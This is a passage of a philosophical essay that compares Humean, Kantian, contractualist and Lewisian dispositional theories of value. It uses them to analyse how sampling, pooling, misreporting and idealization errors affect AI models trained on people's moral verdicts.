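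For an ideal-observer theorist, an insincere verdict could be better evidence than a sincere one. It is less useful to a Humean, for whom idealization has to start from the values a person really holds. If a developer treats the employee's public condemnation of the strike as sincere and reasons carefully from it, adding every relevant fact, the developer will work out what somebody with different values has reason to do. The careful reasoning doesn't correct the initial mistake, and it may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. A lie about a minor preference does limited damage, but one about something central, such as religious faith in a country that punishes unbelief, can distort the conclusions about much of the person's life.

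A skewed sample matters in a different way. If developers could idealize each contributor to their corpus separately, each result would be true for that contributor, however many people from group A the corpus contained. But the results would be evidence about other people only to the extent that those people resemble the contributors. A developer who told everyone in the population that the practice was good would be wrong about 22% of them. Knowing each person's group would not help, because most people in both groups would endorse the practice, so the best guess is the same for everyone.

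Reweighting the corpus gives the right total, but no one's reasons depend on the total or on the pooled answer. In the chemical-plant example, none of the three people held the average accident limit, and what follows from it isn't true from anyone's standpoint. The majority verdicts in the discursive dilemma don't describe any coherent standpoint. The 78% is accurate as the share of people for whom the practice is good, but it gives a user only the odds that the practice is good for her.

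Another problem is that much of the available data consists of judgements about other people's behaviour, such as the comments on the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues studied. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that one person's judgement that another has conclusive reason to do something does not give the other person that reason. A Humean should therefore read the comments as evidence of what the commenters value. They may show that the commenters have reason to object to the behaviour. Whether the poster had reason to behave differently depends on the poster's values, which the data include only as far as the post reveals them.

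Sometimes there may be nothing for a model to predict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone at a café who judges, in full awareness, that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also the salad over the soup. Street holds that people who contradict themselves this directly have not really made either judgement. Neither judgement is deep enough to settle the matter, so the diner seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap and nourishing. The paper presents this as an objection to constructivism, and the objection is fair. A constructivist who accepts the result has to say that a network is wrong if it confidently recommends either dish.

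### When agency sets the standard

Kantian constructivists think that some values follow from being an agent at all, so anyone who reasons correctly will arrive at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out the best-known argument for this, which comes from Christine Korsgaard. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and they answer by relying on roles they value, which Korsgaard calls practical identities. Camille, for example, is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. These roles matter only because she values them, so in valuing them she must also value her capacity to set ends for herself. Other people have the same capacity, and she can't consistently value it only in herself. A member of the Mafia who reasoned this through would find that he couldn't justify his way of life.

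Critics reply that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. For example, a cure is valuable only because there is a disease, but the disease is not valuable. If the critics are right, Korsgaard's argument fails before it establishes anything about other people, and a constructivist is left with the values each person happens to have.

If the argument works, the idealization gap is an error about goodness, and the correct verdict on a question that agency settles is the same for everyone. Sampling and pooling would then not matter in principle, because one agent who reasoned correctly would be enough, however many others reasoned badly. Convergence would also no longer be a guess about human psychology, because if people's idealized verdicts differed, at least one of them would have reasoned incorrectly.

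People's moral verdicts are weak evidence on this view. Condorcet's theorem still applies where its conditions hold, but people form most of their moral opinions without asking what agency requires. A poll of mathematicians is some evidence that a proof is valid, though checking the proof is much better. A poll of people who have never seen the proof is very weak evidence, and a descriptive value model is more like that poll. The model could be useful for gathering arguments that people have written down, but how often an argument appears in the corpus has no bearing on whether it is valid.

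People's testimony can matter more in applying a principle. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, argues that a group of agents can't all adopt principles that destroy or undermine the agency of any of its members. This rules out coercing and deceiving people. But whether a particular employment contract is coercive depends on what else the workers could have done, which they are likely to know. A developer can therefore apply a sound principle wrongly if workers misreport their options or their voices are missing from the data.

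O'Neill also accepts that her test leaves many moral questions open. Some of Camille's obligations, such as those to her pupils, come from roles that other people don't have, and they bind her only if she endorses the roles on reflection. For obligations like these, a pooled answer can be wrong for Camille in the same way as on the Humean view.

### When a single complaint can decide

Contractualists ask which principles people would agree to live by. John Rawls, who brought constructivism into modern moral philosophy, imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or religion. T. M. Scanlon, who doesn't use a veil, holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. This test covers right and wrong, not everything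 that is good, so it can determine only whether a practice is permissible.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is choosing between a cheap incinerator and a clean one. The cheap one saves each household £40 a year, but its smoke gives chronic lung disease to the 50 people who live downwind. The other 950 approve of it. A Scanlonian compares the strongest complaint on each side. Someone downwind can object that the cheap incinerator makes them ill for life, while the strongest objection to the clean one is that it costs each household £40 more a year. People downwind can reasonably reject a principle that permits the cheap incinerator, so buying it is wrong even though 95% of the town approves.

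Frequency is the wrong measure here, and the size of the sampling gap is a poor guide to how much harm it causes. The table shows four datasets from the town.

| Who appears in the data | Share who approve | Sampling gap | Does anyone downwind appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 residents | 95% | 0 points | Yes |
| The 950 and one person from downwind | 99.9% | +4.9 points | Yes |
| The 950 only | 100% | +5 points | No |
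| 50 people from each side | 50% | −45 points | Yes |

For a contractualist, the last dataset is as good as a full census if people explain their verdicts, because it contains the complaint that decides the case, even though it is by far the worst dataset by the usual measure. Leaving out one more person turns the second dataset into the third, which changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a point but removes the decisive complaint. On this view, omitting even a very small group can lead to the wrong verdict, while over-representing a group does little harm.

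This means a developer would do better to work out who a practice might harm and ask them than to rely on a random survey. A random survey of 1,000 people measures well how common a verdict is, but if a practice places a terrible burden on one person in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the survey includes nobody who bears it. The answers also have to include reasons, because a label of "wrong" doesn't show whether the person who gave it has lung disease or dislikes the colour of the chimney.

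Surveying everyone can still miss a valid complaint. Suppose the people downwind don't know that the smoke is making them ill, and all 1,000 verdicts favour the cheap incinerator. Scanlon's test concerns informed agreement, so the complaint counts even though nobody has thought of it. The practice is wrong despite unanimous approval, with an idealization gap of only five points. Fear can also hide a complaint, for example if most people downwind work for the company that runs the incinerator. Exaggerated complaints do less damage. If a homeowner calls a housing project unjust to protect the view from their house, a contractualist weighs the loss of the view and ignores the strong language.

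A complaint can lose to a stronger one. If the town could afford the clean incinerator only by closing its dialysis clinic, a patient who would die as a result could object more strongly than someone with lung disease, and a developer would need to hear from that patient too. Numbers can also matter. Scanlon lets them break ties between equally serious complaints, so a rescuer who can save either one person or five should save the five. In such cases he counts the people who would bear a burden, rather than the people who approve.

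Rawls's procedure gives the same result for the town if we apply it to such a small decision. He argued that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position, which here is living downwind. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the best average outcome. If the saving is worth 1 unit to each of the 950 people and the disease does 15 units of harm to each of the 50, the average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = +0.20, so Harsanyi's choosers would buy the cheap model. They would reject it if more than one person in 16 lived downwind. Over-representation therefore does matter on Harsanyi's version, because a corpus in which 10% of the people came from downwind would give the wrong answer.

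Most pooling rules lose information that Scanlon's and Rawls's accounts need. A majority label leaves out the 5% entirely, and an average gives them little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method comes closer, because it judges responses by the low end of a range of scores. But the score depends on how strongly people object, and someone can object strongly without good reason, so even a complete list of complaints would not show which ones are reasonable. Scanlon thinks that is a further question about reasons, which no procedure of agreement can settle because we would need the answer before we could start the procedure.

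### Caligula

The Humean view implies that someone could have reason to torture people for fun, which many philosophers find intolerable. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has made no mistake about the facts, and none of his other values conflicts with this aim, so on Street's definition he has reason to torture people for fun. The view also implies that somebody who sees no reason to save a drowning child, and whose values don't imply one, has no reason to do it, even if they could do it without any risk or sacrifice.

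Street accepts the result about Caligula but argues that it is less alarming than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she compares moral commitment to love. You met the person you love by accident and could easily have loved someone else, but knowing this doesn't weaken your reasons to care for them. Similarly, we can be fully committed to our concern for others while admitting that it depends on values we might not have had. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that the comparison confuses how strongly love moves us with whether it gives us good reasons. His objection seems right as far as it goes. The comparison explains why Caligula's case need not weaken our own commitments, but it gives us no grounds for criticizing his.

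Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall, according to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013). Much of our certainty that Caligula has no reason to torture may be certainty that torture is morally wrong. Torture could be morally wrong and still be what he has most reason to do.

Other constructivists try to avoid the result. Korsgaard would say that Caligula is incoherent, since he values his own agency but violates everyone else's. James Lenman, a Humean, thinks that shared deliberation justifies moral reasons, and that a community working out how to live would rule out torture for fun. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, accepts that reasons are relative and uses the philosophy of language to make this easier to accept. On this proposal, "torture is wrong" makes the same claim whoever says it, but its truth depends on the speaker's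 values. We can then truly say that torture is wrong and disagree with Caligula when he denies it, though this doesn't change what reasons he has.

None of this gives anyone else a reason to help Caligula. His victims and the rest of us have good reason to stop him. A company makes no mistake about value if its chatbot refuses to plan his tortures, but it would be a mistake for the chatbot to tell him that his own values condemn what he is doing.

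A descriptive value model could easily make that mistake. When statisticians have only a few answers from a person, they often move their estimate of that person's view toward the population average, because an extreme answer may be a fluke. Suppose Caligula rates torture +4 on a scale from −4 to +4, the population's average is −3.8, and the model gives his own answer a weight of one quarter. The model then estimates his view as 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−3.8) = −1.85, which is disapproval. This method reduces error over the whole population, and the instability that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found is a good argument for it. But it treats an unusual value as noise. For a Humean, −1.85 is neither what Caligula thinks nor what he would think if he reasoned perfectly.

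A real tyrant would probably love somebody, hate his own pain and want people to admire him, and he might find on reflection that these values counted against his cruelty. His idealized verdict could then be close to the average. Even so, the model's answer would be based on data about other people, when the correct answer depended on what else the tyrant valued.

On Kantian and contractualist accounts, the correction moves the estimate in the right direction, because torture disregards the victims' agency and the victims could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. But the direction depends on who else is in the population. Among people who enjoyed cruelty, the same formula would turn a lone objector's condemnation into approval. It would have done something similar to the judgement of an early opponent of the slave trade in a country where most people accepted it. The formula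 uses only a person's distance from the average, which can be the same for the abolitionist and Caligula.

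## Which errors matter if goodness is what we are disposed to value

Constructivists start from what a person already judges to be a reason. David Lewis starts from what people want, including things they would want only after imagining them properly. In his theory, value depends on a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it.

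### Lewis, Railton and Smith

Lewis (1999; first published in 1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The definition depends on what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, sets out Lewis's answers. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would stop desires the cigarette without valuing it. It is also possible to value something without desiring it, as when someone finds opera dull but wishes they enjoyed it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing, that is, when we imagine as vividly and accurately as possible what it would be like.

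Lewis calls the theory subjective because it explains value by our attitudes, but people can still be mistaken about what is valuable. Someone who has never pictured a quiet life in detail may sincerely call it worthless and be wrong, because they would value it if they did picture it. Lewis also denies that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, though he admits his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

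Peter Railton imagines an adviser, who is the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. In "Moral Realism" (1986) he describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relies on full rationality and adds that fully rational people would all agree. Put briefly:

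- Lewis: x is a value if and only if we would desire to desire x if we imagined it fully.
- Railton: x is good for a person if and only if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them, as they actually are, to want x.
- Smith: there is reason to do x in some situation if and only if every fully rational person would want x done in that situation.

Lewis's conditions demand the least knowledge. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that they require completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

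### Verdicts, choices and desires

A descriptive value model predicts people's verdicts, but Lewis defines value by what people would desire to desire. This difference can cause an error prior to all four gaps. A network could predict exactly what everyone would say under ideal conditions and still be wrong about what is valuable, if their verdicts differ from what they would desire to desire.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Smith distinguishes between recognizing a norm and embracing it. A person may know that etiquette calls for a third-person reply to a third-person letter and have no wish to reply that way. An annotator can likewise label an act "wrong" because it breaks a local rule that the annotator doesn't care about. Smith also quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on people who are exhausted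 or in despair. They can see how good something would be and still feel no desire for it, though they may wish they did.

Developers who record what people do may still face the problem, because behaviour can also differ from what people desire to desire, as addiction shows. Flanagan, in *What is it like to be an addict*, recalls that he wanted not to use and sincerely told his family and doctors so, but used again and again.

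| Person | Verdict | Behaviour | What the person desires to desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows a rule of etiquette but doesn't care about it | "People should follow it" | Ignores it | Nothing in particular |
| Someone too depressed to see friends | "Seeing friends is good" | Stays at home | To see friends |
| Someone with an addiction | "Using is bad" | Uses | Not to use |

In the first case the behaviour is the better guide to what the person values. In the other two it is the verdict.

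People's choices in real cases can differ considerably from their verdicts about imagined ones. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that a machine was about to give five mice a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. Of the participants who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. People's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did with the real mice. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that psychologists use such dilemmas mainly to study how people think, not to forecast their behaviour.

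That reply defends the dilemmas as a research tool, but a developer who treats the answers as a record of what people want still has a problem. The 84% is not obviously better for Lewis's purposes. People with mice in front of them presumably have a clearer idea of what a shock involves, which brings them closer to his ideal conditions. But they also had to decide in seconds, and a choice shows what someone wanted most at the time. Some who pressed the button may have wished they were less willing to. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants what they wanted to want.

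A label of "wrong" for an act is also not directly a judgement about value, because Lewis's definition is about which things are good, and Nolan reports that Lewis rejected the idea that morality consists in producing as much good as possible. Even a label such as "loyalty is good" is ambiguous. In letters from 1991, Lewis distinguished pursuing a value, which means trying to have it oneself, from promoting it, which means trying to make it common in the world. Most people who value loyalty presumably want to be loyal to their own friends. If a network learned that loyalty is good and advised a user to betray one friend so that two strangers would stay loyal to each other, it would be wrong about what these people value.

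### Unexpressed dispositions

If verdicts do express what people desire to desire, the idealization gap is an error about goodness, as it is for Firth's ideal observer, but it includes fewer of the defects that researchers have measured. Lewis's conditions correct for false beliefs about a thing and for failing to imagine it vividly. They don't require impartiality, and Nolan quotes him as saying that "our moral aims are egocentric", a word that for Lewis includes concern for one's family or country. On this account, someone who vividly imagines the lives of several strangers and still wants to help a sister first is not mistaken.

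Experiments with a veil of ignorance make people more impartial by hiding a fact from them, so their results mean something different here. For Lewis, hiding what an option would be like for the person choosing can only move that person away from ideal conditions. Studies that raise people's factual knowledge fit Railton's theory better than Lewis's, because a voter can pass a quiz about elections without knowing what it would be like to live under the policy they support.

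Misreporting is again only a fault in the evidence, but correcting the lies isn't enough, because people can have dispositions they have never had a chance to notice. Sobel gives the example of someone who has never wanted pineapple but would love it if they tried it. A confidential survey wouldn't reveal this, because the person isn't hiding anything.

Even when people already value something, their statements are only a small part of the evidence. According to *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, valuing one's marriage consists partly in being disposed to say that one does, but also in working through tensions without resentment and being willing to compromise one's career. Text records people saying what they value much more often than it records how they handle tensions or what they are willing to compromise.

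### Who "we" are

In the running example, 78% of people would endorse the practice under ideal conditions and 22% would not. Whether the practice is a value depends on who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this kind of nonconvergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories. The table shows what follows from three readings of "we", and whether a network that outputs "not good" would be correct on each.

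| Who "we" are | Is the practice a value? | Is "not good" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No, because 22% would not value it | Yes |
| Most people | Yes | No |
| The speaker and those with the same disposition | For 78% of speakers | For 22% of speakers |

On the first reading, the network is right by luck. It outputs "not good" because too many people in the corpus now reject the practice, though many of them would change their minds. The practice actually fails to be a value because some people would go on rejecting it.

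Lewis doesn't choose one of these readings in advance. Nolan explains that, on Lewis's account, who "we" are may depend on how widely people share a disposition. If all of humanity would value something, the speaker can speak for everyone. If not, "we" may shrink to a smaller group and, in the extreme case, to the speaker alone. A developer therefore can't decide which population to sample before measuring what people are disposed to value, because the right population depends on the result. As with Firth's divided observers, that population may not match any group the developer has recorded.

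Leaving people out of the corpus can therefore change whose values the model describes. In the earlier case, 30% of group A and 95% of group B would favour a practice under ideal conditions. Supporters then make up 56% of the population but only 39.75% of the people in the corpus. If "we" means most people, the practice is a value for the population but not for the people who wrote the corpus. A developer who idealized every writer perfectly would be right about what those writers value, but wrong to give everyone else the same answer. Firth would say that the developer had poor evidence about a single fact, whereas for Lewis the developer may have good evidence about a different fact.

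If "we" refers to a smaller group than the one whose verdicts a developer combines, a single pooled answer is false for some of the people who receive it. The same is true on the Humean view.

Smith's requirement is stricter, because a single fully rational dissenter is enough to defeat it. If everyone in the example were fully rational and 22% still had no wish to see the practice adopted, nobody would have a reason of this kind to adopt it. Nobody would have such a reason to oppose it either, since 78% would favour it. Smith expects people to converge, but he acknowledges in the 1989 symposium that someone could accept a dispositional theory of what moral judgements mean and conclude that none of them is true. If that conclusion were right, a network that gave any confident moral verdict would be wrong, however representative its data.

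### When idealizing people changes the answer

The conditional fallacy is the mistake of defining what is true of someone now by how they would respond in conditions that would change the thing in question. Suppose a beginner is wondering whether to pick wild mushrooms for dinner. If she knew everything about mushrooms, she would happily pick them, because she could tell the edible ones from the deadly ones. It doesn't follow that picking them is good for her without that knowledge.

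Railton's adviser, a fully informed version of the beginner, avoids this mistake. She would want her actual self to leave the mushrooms alone, because her actual self can't recognize a death cap. But someone who knew everything might find their former self so limited that they no longer cared much about that person's projects.

Definitions of goodness that involve an adviser require different data from those that don't. To apply Railton's definition, the organizers of a deliberative poll would also need to ask participants what they want for someone who still knows as little as they did that morning. The two answers will often be the same, for example when the question is whether a law is fair. When they differ, a system trained on the choices of well-informed people may give dangerous advice to people who know less.

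A related difficulty is that a disposition can disappear as soon as the conditions for testing it arrive. Lewis discusses such cases in his 1997 paper *Finkish Dispositions*. One of his examples is Saul Kripke's "killer yellow", an imaginary shade that would instantly kill anyone who saw it. It is still yellow, even though nobody would live to see it as yellow. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, many philosophers think cases of vanishing dispositions have decisively refuted the simple view that having a disposition just means that one would respond in a certain way if the conditions arose.

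Lewis's solution is to look at whatever in the object or person causes the response, and ask what it would cause if it stayed the same when the conditions arose. A man who is content in his village might become too restless to value village life if he vividly imagined a thousand other lives. On Lewis's approach, we ask how the man's current psychology would respond to an accurate picture of village life if the imagining didn't change that psychology.

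This instruction is sensible but hard to follow, because imagination is supposed to be able to change what people want. Someone has to decide which changes come from the man's present psychology responding to a better picture, and which come from a new psychology replacing it. Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists presents the same problem. A survey before and after such an experience can show that people's answers changed, but it can't show which kind of change occurred.

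### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Full information may also be impossible. Sobel recalls that he, Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb argued in earlier work that no one could have an accurate idea of every life they might lead. In his example, to know what each possible first kiss would be like, a person would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, which they could do only once.

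The problem extends to any experience that depends on what came before it. Ten such experiences can come in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and a person can live through only one of them. The problem remains even if we imagine someone who tries each life, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers all of them at the end, because remembering a sheltered childhood after years in politics is not much like having a sheltered view of the world. Rosati adds that what people notice and appreciate in a life depends on their character, so perhaps no one person can appreciate every life from the inside.

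Sobel accepts that this objection would damage full-information accounts if nobody could answer it, but he still considers informed desire the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being. The objection is less serious for modest comparisons, such as between living in a city and living in a village. John Stuart Mill thought that the better of two options is the one preferred by people who know both, and many people have lived in both places. A developer could give more weight to what they say. But people tend to move to villages because they expect to like them, so those who have tried both probably like village life more than others would.

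Lewis's theory identifies values one at a time, so it doesn't need a ranking of whole lives. Nolan reports that Lewis offered no account of how to balance values and believed that some can't be measured against each other. A reward model will rank a lie told out of loyalty against a hurtful truth even if loyalty and honesty have no common measure. On Lewis's view, that ranking could be baseless even if the model had learned from one perfectly informed person.

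### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

All of this assumes that people's idealized responses have more authority than their actual ones. David Enoch argues in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that philosophers who explain value by people's responses can't justify this assumption. He compares idealization to maintaining a watch. We replace the battery because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Likewise, idealizing people's responses makes sense if the responses help them discover what is valuable, but seems pointless if the responses are what make things valuable.

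Sobel sets out the other justifications for idealization that Enoch considers. One is that idealization gives more plausible results, since people obviously want some things that are bad for them. Enoch replies that a theory needs some reason in its favour besides producing the right answers. Another justification comes from Lewis, who pointed out that when we're unsure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He allows an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value. Sobel counts both Lewis and Railton among them, so Enoch's challenge is weaker against these two than it first appears.

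Sobel's own answer is that idealization gives people an accurate picture of the option they are considering. He describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. The independent fact for her to discover is what the marriage would be like, not its value.

A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream works in the same way. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a lingering taste, such as toothpaste, doesn't distort the result. They can do this without knowing which flavour the person will prefer or believing that one flavour is best regardless of what the person thinks.

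Enoch also holds that these philosophers should start from actual desires, because they want a person's good not to be alien to that person. Sobel replies that people rarely find their better-informed desires alien. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good because they expect to want what a well-informed person would choose. And if every actual desire had authority, so would desires that people reject in themselves, such as Flanagan's desire to use. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

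Sobel seems right to me about desires that rest on a false picture. His answer also gives us a way to choose between idealization procedures, which Carlsmith found hard. In the train dilemma, discussion counts as an improvement if it gave the students a better idea of what diverting the train involves, but not if it only made them worry about what the group would think. The answer is less convincing for a desire a person doesn't have yet. The person who has never wanted pineapple has no false picture of it to correct, and it is less clear why a desire they would acquire should already count.

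If Enoch is right, and someone still explains value by people's responses, the standard becomes what people actually value, and the idealization gap is no longer an error. But Sobel mentions an intermediate position from the philosopher Donald Hubin, who relies only on the things people already want for their own sake. On this view, a parent who condemns a vaccine because of a false story is still making a mistake, because the parent already wants a healthy child and is wrong about how to protect the child's health. Enoch thinks that Hubin also has to explain why only some actual desires count.

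Suppose 15 of the 22 points in the running example come from mistakes about means and the other 7 from people who would acquire new ends. The table shows how far the share in the corpus, 33.25%, is from each standard.

| Standard | Share in favour | Error of the share in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| What people would value under ideal conditions | 78% | −44.75 points |
| What people would favour if they knew the means to their present ends | 71% | −37.75 points |
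| What people value now | 56% | −22.75 points |

If Enoch's argument succeeds against both Sobel and Hubin, about half of the original error disappears, and the remaining 22.75 points come entirely from misreporting and sampling.
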